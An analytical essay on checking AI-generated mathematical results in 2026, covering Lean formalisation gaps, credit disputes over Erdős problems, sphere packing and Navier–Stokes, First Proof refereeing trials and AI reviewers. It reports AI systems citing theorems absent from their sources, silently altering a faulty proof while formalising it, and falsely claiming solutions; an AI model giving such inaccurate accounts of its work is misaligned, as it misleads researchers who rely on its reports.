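Xena's count does not establish whether the other 252 or so statements are faithful in every detail. According to the post, people had not yet done the necessary tests systematically, but there is no reason to expect them to fail. Famous problems with short statements are probably safe because so many people look at them. More obscure results that need hundreds of lines of new definitions deserve more suspicion.

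A newer addition to the repository is more clearly labelled. In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also match it in the finer sense used in calculus. Lean has checked that at least one exception exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers argue for further results, including that there are infinitely many exceptions. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's release note states that the Lean proof doesn't cover these.

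A paper and a Lean proof can prove the same theorem in different ways. The main paper on exotic four-spheres distinguishes them with a tool called Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a method that counts solutions of certain equations from physics. Lean has therefore confirmed that an exotic four-sphere exists, but it has not checked the main paper's argument.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how easily a chatbot can correct a faulty proof while translating it into Lean. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot corrected the factorisation to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and returned a valid Lean proof.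 Anyone who treated that Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted the faulty factorisation as correct.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function's output using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest lemma in the code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and it uses a slightly different infinite sum. In another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ between the paper and the code. The Lean code still proves the Navier–Stokes theorem, because the weaker lemmas are enough. The mismatches don't show that the paper contains errors, and Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming it does. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean proof for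 it.

The same paper argues that no computer can solve the general problem of translating mathematical prose faithfully, because prose is ambiguous. This limit applies to a single automatic procedure for every possible text. Two specialists can still agree on what a particular theorem means, which is what most of the October release requires.

### Whether to formalise everything first

Some people would go further than AGMAI and require laboratories to formalise every proof before release. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code, so this rule would have kept their shared error out of the repository. It would also have protected manuscripts that build on others, such as the one on Hilbert's tenth problem.

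Formalisation used to be far too slow for such a rule. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, contrasts a traditional estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours OpenAI's system took to verify the Navier–Stokes proof. If each of the 419 manuscripts without a formalised main result in October had taken 17 hours, formalising them one after another would have taken almost 300 days, but a company with enough computers could have run many at once. This is only a rough guide, since the Navier–Stokes effort was exceptional in difficulty and resources.

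Delays caused by missing definitions are harder to eliminate. Mathlib covers algebra well but has large gaps in differential geometry and partial differential equations. In those areas a laboratory has to define the underlying concepts before it can state its theorem, and if it does so with AI, somebody must then read thousands of lines of new definitions. A strict rule would therefore delay results in some fields much longer than in others, for reasons unrelated to how likely the proofs are to be right.

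The proofs can also be too large for outsiders to check easily. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of the author's computer. The author could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Another objection is that a certificate explains nothing. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, argues that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, which hypothesis the proof mainly depends on, and what they could teach a student. The most valuable part of a paper may be an argument in the middle of it that somebody later uses for another purpose. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results verified in Lean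 but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and would not claim to know that they are true without studying them personally.

Friedman is right that most people who accept a Lean proof are relying on others. But anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check they rely on, which makes it better than a laboratory's opinion of its own work. Trombetti's point is a good reason not to stop at formalisation, but it doesn't count against formalising first. A reader who knows that a theorem is true can concentrate on finding the idea behind it, although the written proof, which Lean doesn't check, may still contain mistakes. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a similar view. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), formal proof should supplement existing practice, and neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces the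 authors' responsibility for their claims.

AGMAI's compromise, which is to formalise as much as possible and state the status of the rest, seems better than a strict rule. It lets a correct proof reach specialists while the foundations of its field are still being formalised. However, it works only if the stated status is specific, and OpenAI's general warning about unformalised results was not specific enough. Where Mathlib already has the definitions, a laboratory could, with little extra work, also publish a formal statement of every main theorem on the day of release, with or without a proof. Specialists could then start checking the statements at once, and a Lean proof released a month later would have to prove those same statements.

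## Whether a correct result is new and properly credited

Even if Lean has accepted a proof and specialists agree that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the theorem could have appeared in a journal decades ago, or the proof could depend on someone else's published argument. A result is new if nobody has published it before, even in different terms. It is properly credited if its paper cites the earlier work that supplied the main ideas and makes clear which ideas are the author's own. A checker must check novelty and credit separately, because the proof of a new theorem can use uncredited ideas, and a paper can give a new proof of an old theorem.

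Lean can't determine whether a result is new or properly credited, because it doesn't check the bibliography. A referee who reads only the proof can't tell much more, since the proof doesn't show who found it first. The referee has to know the literature or search it. One earlier paper containing the theorem is enough to show that it isn't new, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that it is, because an earlier paper may be in another language or use different terms.

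A failed AI search can easily lead to a claim of novelty. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Mossel (2026) describes how a model reports that it couldn't find a result, and its user then declares the result new. Mossel argues that outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone's work unless they have the training data and the full record of prompts and responses. That is true of how the model got the result, but whether a theorem has appeared before depends on the published literature, which anyone can search.

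### Old solutions to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them at erdosproblems.com in 2023. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" there. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

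Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. As The Decoder explained, "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Bloom didn't need to check any mathematics to correct the claim, because he had written the labels himself.

The columnist Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. That seems unfair, because the model had done a useful literature search, and the people describing the search falsely presented the answers as the model's own.

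On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had, by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of the kind, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

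In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported a systematic attempt to solve 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about 70% of the thirteen problems it settled had already been solved. The figure would surely be lower for famous conjectures, which specialists watch closely, but many of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release are not famous.

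### The ten results of August 2026

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 had Lean proofs, and mathematicians complained about credit rather than correctness. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as Willison (2026) records in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Within days, experts objected to two of the ten.

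One result concerns how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. Mathematicians often obtain upper limits on the density from special functions that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies introduced. OpenAI's proof applies the Mellin transform to these functions. The transform breaks a function into powers of its variable, much as the Fourier transform breaks it into waves.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised the step because he and Cohn had used it in a 2016 paper. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) complained that OpenAI presented the step as its first new idea and did not cite the 2016 paper. The step is presented this way in the model's account of how it found the ten proofs. OpenAI published that account alongside the paper. A Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned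 the 2016 paper as the first hit, but an hour later OpenAI's posting ranked above it.

It is less clear whether the 2016 paper was missing from the bibliography. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, reports that OpenAI's paper does cite it, but only once and for a preliminary step. Miller wrote on 3 August, and OpenAI's paper was updated on 6 August, according to the bibliography of *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026). OpenAI may have added the citation after the complaint, or it may have been in the paper all along but not in the narration Miller was reading. Either way, a citation for a different step would not answer the complaint.

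The other disputed result was the first example of a group that isn't sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. In 2016 Gábor Kun showed that finite approximations to certain groups split, after a small change, into well-connected pieces. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom proved strong results about approximations that consist of a single such piece. OpenAI's model matched the separate pieces and extracted one approximation from them. Applying the 2019 theorem to this approximation leads to a contradiction.

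In this case the paper gave credit. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Kun works, noted on 4 August that the manuscript names both earlier theorems as its principal inputs. The fault lay in the announcement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution, and blamed "the big PR machine". The field had also kept advancing. *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, a follow-up paper by Fournier-Facio (2026), mentions a theorem by Alekseev and Thom that developed the 2019 ideas further. That theorem appeared on 7 August but had been circulating for a month, so specialists had it before OpenAI's release.

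Miller told Scientific American that the problem seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. The article cites no formal code. Miller and Fournier-Facio appeal to the standard academics apply to each other. Under that standard, Miller says, someone who announces a stunning theorem but plagiarises its lesser details gets both the recognition and the embarrassment. US federal rules on publicly funded research are narrower. They count plagiarism as misconduct only if a person commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error.

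By that test, the sphere-packing case would depend on whether it is reckless to publish without a search that takes a few seconds. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was acting "in a deliberate way", but in his statement he also suggested that OpenAI was careless about citations, or that its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer trace where an idea came from. He hoped it was the latter. One badly credited step and one false announcement show poor attribution, but they are weak evidence of a deliberate system.

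OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper. It also removed the announcement's phrase about a decade without progress, though flyingpenguin complains that it kept the original date and did not note the change. On 16 August Miller was still waiting for an answer.

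The reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, which was not about correctness. The passage on attribution in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains why the company didn't claim human authorship of proofs its system generated, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for crediting earlier mathematicians. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers hold that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. If so, responsibility for the references has to fall on the people or company that publish the paper.

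### Who was first on Navier–Stokes

The September dispute was mainly about who obtained a result first and whether one side had benefited from the other's unpublished work. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity. In the forced version of either problem, an outside force acts on the fluid, and the prize rules require that force to be smooth.

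By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved that solutions to a version of the Euler equations can blow up under a force that isn't smooth. They built the flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each well behaved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, extended this to a smooth force with the help of several AI models. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August and announced it just before midnight on 7 September. OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

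OpenAI concedes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began the work after staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had resolved two of the prize problems. They set their new model to work on all the prize problems still open, and its agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. After verifying the proof, OpenAI contacted the pair, believing they had solved the same problem, and learned that their result was about the forced Euler equations. OpenAI recognises their priority for that result. It says its own Euler result is different, being for the unforced equations, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

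Buckmaster was not satisfied. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. When he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions, he was told only that it did not look up user data. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the forced version, because he knew of almost nobody else attempting it. OpenAI's account offers an innocent explanation for this: it gave different groups of agents all the official versions of the problem. Buckmaster did not accuse OpenAI of using the data and wrote that he did not know whether it had.

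OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The following evening it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training", as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the whole project, which had lasted most of a year.

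The two sides also disagree about a private call on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge's removal from authorship and threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. TNW suggests that OpenAI's agent logs and the data terms of the products the pair used could settle the question about their drafts.

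The debt to earlier work is much less disputed. Quanta Magazine found that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) adds that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that those two and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites, had suggested. Experts could establish this from the published papers within two days, without seeing any logs.

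### When a model finds an old idea by itself

A model might rediscover an idea without copying it. The Mellin transform is a standard tool, and a good analyst working on sphere packing could well try it without having read Miller and Cohn. Miller takes the resemblance between the passages as a sign that the model was trained on the 2016 paper. That may be so, but the model may still not have drawn on the paper for this step.

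The narration that OpenAI published with the ten results has a section on the Mellin step. The model wrote this narration afterwards, reconstructing it from reasoning records that OpenAI kept private, so it is weak evidence of where the idea came from. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling its ten compressed summaries for the October release "reasoning traces".

Mathematicians can decide whether a citation is missing without knowing how the later author found the idea. When they learn that someone published their idea earlier, they cite that work, even if they had never heard of it, so that readers know who was first and where else the idea appears. A charge of plagiarism, by contrast, depends on where the author got the idea. OpenAI could have credited Miller and Cohn for the Mellin step while maintaining that its model found it independently.

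The duty to give credit does not cover common knowledge, as Mossel accepts. Nobody cites a source for integration by parts, for example. But a step that a specialist can trace to one section of one paper is well outside that exception.

### Finding such faults across hundreds of papers

AGMAI wants laboratories to search the literature before they release a result, and models can do some of this work. In 2025, GPT-5 found ten solutions in the literature that Bloom had missed, though he knows these problems as well as anyone. The nine solutions DeepMind found are further evidence. People can quickly confirm a match by reading the old paper.

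However, these successes came from searching for whole theorems, which have statements to look for. Finding the source of an uncredited step is harder, because it may be a few lines in the middle of a paper on another subject, and somebody has to notice that the step is worth searching for. If each of the 722 October manuscripts has ten important steps, a thorough search would cover more than 7,000 steps. A company with thousands of agents could run that many searches. The larger worry is how often they would miss a source, and DeepMind's nine successes don't show how many old solutions it overlooked. A laboratory could measure this by testing its search on steps whose sources experts already know, including some published under other names.

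Even a good search helps only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. The 2016 sphere-packing paper was the first hit on Google, but OpenAI failed to credit it for the Mellin step. Somebody also has to open each cited paper, because models have a record of inventing references when asked for them, as Mossel notes.

Writing to people who have published related work before a result is released would probably catch many of the cases that a search misses. Miller noticed the uncredited Mellin step on the second page of the model's narration, soon after a friend showed him the release. Even if OpenAI had not thought of Miller, it could have written to Cohn, his coauthor on the 2016 paper, because the narration already discussed Cohn's work. Asking three people about each of the 372 result families would take about 1,100 messages, which is manageable for the company, though some specialists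 would receive many requests.

The Navier–Stokes case is the best evidence on how such notice works, and it is mixed. OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge before publication, learned that they had been first on forced Euler, and said so in its announcement. But they also discussed who would publish when and under whose name, and each side ended up giving its own version in public. Notice may go better when the laboratory sends a draft and asks only what is missing from the references. This would still alert possible rivals to an unpublished result, and it would not reach anyone the laboratory didn't know about.

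Open comment after release has been the fastest check so far. A reader identified the 1977 solution to Problem 333 within hours, and Miller complained about the Mellin step two days after OpenAI published the ten results. Comments can also reveal connections that a simple search would miss. After the October release, the mathematician Ian Agol pointed out that earlier work by Dvir was relevant to the crucial step of a manuscript on a non-sofic group, as *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) acknowledges. Anyone trying to understand the step would want to know about Dvir's work, though its relevance doesn't show that the model borrowed from it.

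All these comments came from people who were already following the problem. In a field with few readers, missing credit may go unnoticed for as long as an error would. Readers also need a place to object. Bloom's site has a page for each problem where anyone can comment publicly, but Miller found no contact address for OpenAI's ten results.

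## How experts referee AI proofs and how hundreds can be shared out

Open comment leaves gaps because volunteers read what interests them, whereas an editor can send referees a paper that nobody would have picked up. The fullest trial of refereeing on AI-written proofs took place in June 2026, when the organisers of First Proof ran a second batch of ten problems. Anyone could enter the first batch, in February, and nobody formally graded the entries. For the second, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited mathematicians to grade the results (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

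### The second First Proof batch

The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that needed an unusual insight. Each contributor needed a proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public. Contributors wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. Another expert refereed each human proof.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on public AI models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the questions. The organisers then dropped two problems because a model had immediately reduced one to a known result and found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. Gilbert, who contributed one of the candidate problems, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20. The models tested in April solved none of the final ten.

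Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and have them criticise and improve one another's work. ProofCouncil came mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

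The organisers asked the contributors to suggest expert referees. They recruited 30, three for each problem, after several rounds of invitations. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and received a modest payment. The editors used animal names to hide the systems' identities and gave each solution to two or three referees, who could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgement.

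Referees gave most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, writing and citations. The four possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A referee unsure whether a gap called for minor or major revisions had to choose minor if a specialist could certainly repair it, so that nobody would need to review the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

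| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The organisers counted the first two ratings as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors left it without an answer to problem 6. Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives ProofCouncil's score as six, while *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as "six or seven" because some answers in the trial fell close to the line between a pass and a fail.

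### What the referees found

Some of the failed proofs would have looked sound to anyone who didn't check the citations. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few easy steps from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that their cited sources don't appear to contain, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas.

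ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was harder to spot. The problem was to decide whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions that together have probability zero, and ruling out those exceptions was the difficult part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this mistake.

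Other solutions were wrong from the start. On problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the true answer, and on problem 10 it invented a definition of the main concept. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in problem 4. Referees who know the field can catch errors like these quickly.

The referees also noticed that many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but became vague at the hardest point. A referee with a long AI-written manuscript will therefore often learn more in an hour by working out where the main difficulty lies and reading that part first than by starting at the beginning.

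A pass in this trial did not mean that a journal would have accepted the paper. All three systems that passed on problem 2 adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Two never cited Schwartz, although they reused even his labels for the parts of the figure. Because the rules barred marking down a correct proof for its citations, all three needed only minor revisions.

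Checking the solutions took a lot of work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. On problem 8, the referees spent a long time on a "fact" that ProofCouncil had wrongly attributed to the literature. They decided it was probably true but would need a substantial proof. A referee for problem 10 estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution.

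Thirty referees working for two days make 60 person-days, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions. At that rate, checking the 419 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release that had no formalised main result in the first days would take about 645 person-days. The real figure would be higher. First Proof capped solutions at 12 pages, while the ten papers OpenAI released in August averaged about 25. The June referees also had a correct human proof for comparison, and most read several attempts at the same problem, so they had to learn the background only once. Even if the work took three times as long, a thousand mathematicians could do it in two days each, though finding the right two or three for each manuscript would be harder.

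AI systems have improved since June. In a third batch, which 30 reviewers graded on 8 and 9 October, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, according to First Proof (2026). Reviewers judged only four of Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations. The organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to withhold proofs that were probably wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, held back five answers, but that only three of the five it submitted were correct. This is a small sample, but it is a reason for caution about any collection that a model has helped to select.

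### Two results that drew a crowd

A laboratory with one important result can have it checked much more closely. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among *n* points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*, and the term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, for infinitely many values of *n*.

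OpenAI gave the proof to outside mathematicians before announcing the result on 20 May 2026, and they checked it and believed it, according to Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), with a shorter and somewhat more general version of the argument and their own reflections. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that OpenAI had solicited the paper. Tim Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that if a human had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

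The nine seem to have worked hard on it. Another of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believed the same people would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. Her remark is quoted in a reader's comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus.

More people read the proof once it was public. The bibliography of *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists an online discussion of the best possible exponent, which began the day after the announcement, and a paper in which Will Sawin, also one of the nine, gives an explicit bound. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that two separate Lean formalisations existed by June, one of 14,831 lines and the other of about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them, so an error in either theorem could affect both formalisations.

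Many researchers turned to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only after it was public. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three terms each. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation found by its own model.

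The Lean proof had already shown that the hypothesis was false, so researchers could spend those days working out why. With the unit-distance proof, the nine mathematicians had to check the argument and understand it at the same time. Starting with a Lean proof makes better use of experts, but it requires having one on the first day, and 419 of the October manuscripts had none for their main results.

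### Whether less famous results get the same attention

The October results almost certainly don't all need nine readers, the number used in May. Giving nine readers to each of the 419 unformalised manuscripts would require almost 3,800 readings. According to Leech and colleagues, the release solved 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. If that ranking is even roughly right, about three quarters of the 372 problems are little known outside their speciality.

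Some specialists did look beyond the famous results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the first days after the release. In one, Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer would be an obvious referee for that step, but his comment is about recognising the method, which is much quicker than checking that the model applied it correctly.

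Others had reasons to hold back. Brendan Hassett of Brown University found that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read, according to Signal Desk. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for somebody else to read it, or wait for a Lean proof. Waiting is sensible for each person, since a week spent on a false proof is mostly wasted, but if everyone who could read a manuscript waits, nobody checks it.

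Something like this had already happened with AI-written papers from amateurs. Thomas Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would read. Terence Tao, one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site, has stepped away from that community to do other work. Somebody therefore has to decide who reads each result in the obscure part of the October release.

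### Deciding what to read first

The simplest rule is to start with the most important theorems, because errors in them would mislead the most people. But specialists read those anyway, as they did with the 7/8 theorem, so a coordinator who ranked manuscripts only by fame would mostly send referees to papers that already have readers.

Referees would do better to also consider how many other results depend on each manuscript. Suppose one manuscript has 20 pages, a 5% chance of a fatal error, and five others that rely on it. A fatal error would leave all six results without support, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 results. Another manuscript has 60 pages and a 10% chance of a fatal error, but nothing relies on it, so its expected loss is 0.1. Per page, the short manuscript is nine times as urgent to check, even though it is less likely to be wrong. For the same reason, referees should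 read the two manuscripts that the result on Hilbert's tenth problem depends on before they start on its 62 pages.

Software can make a first map of these links from the bibliographies, but a person has to confirm that each proof needs the theorem it cites, because a citation may be only a passing mention. A manuscript can be taken off the list of those whose correctness needs checking if it has a Lean proof that covers the theorem other manuscripts use.

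The coordinator also has to find suitable referees. First Proof could ask the people who set the problems to suggest some, but for an AI-written manuscript there is nobody to ask. It is probably best to invite mathematicians whose methods the proof uses, as Sauer's case suggests. They are also the people most likely to notice missing credit.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models could read every manuscript first and pass the suspicious ones to people. Researchers have already tried this on published work. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to count mistakes in published papers about AI. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran a large computational search for errors in papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics.

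The most relevant figures come from a study that Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, who also works on ProofCouncil, summarised in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, they sorted the counterexamples by severity. Major errors required reworking a central claim, minor errors had a simple repair, and the mildest category covered statements whose intended meaning was clear but which were false if read literally.

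Major errors appeared in 39 of 656 papers (5.95%) from January 2025 to July 2026, and in two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September 2026. The share with minor errors also fell, from about 30% to 16%. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 newer papers would have had major errors, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 1%. The fall in major errors is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the newer figure depends on only two papers.

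Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had begun to run an AI check before posting and had fixed what it found. More of the recent papers may also have been partly written by AI, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those two months. A model wrote all of the October manuscripts, so a clean result from an AI reviewer is good news if the earlier change came from authors fixing their errors, but it may mean very little if models overlook mistakes in AI-written proofs. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in both human-written and AI-written proofs and comparing how many the reviewer catches.

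The method also catches fewer kinds of error than refereeing. One counterexample can refute a theorem about every object of some kind, but it can't refute a claim that some object exists. Disproofs by counterexample, such as 78 of the October results, are usually claims of the second kind. A search for counterexamples also can't find a gap in the proof of a true theorem. The 5.95% therefore does not estimate how many papers have faulty proofs.

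In First Proof, models inside the harnesses reviewed one another's work, and human referees could then see which errors the models had missed. Three of ProofCouncil's nine solutions in June still failed, although one was openly presented as incomplete. The harnesses also tried to check their citations, and Abouzaid and colleagues saw many failures there too.

Panels of AI reviewers can also fail because of software errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem and three other models reviewed the attempt. Two rejected it, and at least one of them identified fatal flaws. The third returned a software error, which the program stored as a rejection, so the rejection looked unanimous. This did no harm because the attempt was wrong, but the same kind of error could count as an expert objection to a correct proof. Coordinators should therefore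 keep each reviewer's reasons along with the verdict.

For now, AI reviewers are best at raising objections. A specialist can often confirm a counterexample or a false citation in much less time than it takes to read the whole paper, so even a reviewer that raises some false alarms saves time. A report of no errors saves much less time, because someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

### What a random sample would show

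Referees could estimate how many of the 419 unformalised manuscripts are wrong by reading a random sample. Suppose they read 60 thoroughly and find no fatal error. If a share *p* of the manuscripts is wrong, the chance that all 60 are sound is about (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 0.2% when *p* is 10%, and 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The referees could therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the collection, or roughly 20 manuscripts, is wrong. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the seventh of the collection they have already read, lowers this limit to 18.

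Refereeing 60 manuscripts at First Proof's pace would take about 92 person-days, a reasonable amount of work for the first trustworthy figure on the whole collection. A single fatal error in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 7.7%, or 32 manuscripts. For the much stronger assurance that fewer than five manuscripts are wrong, referees would have to read about 190 and find them all sound.

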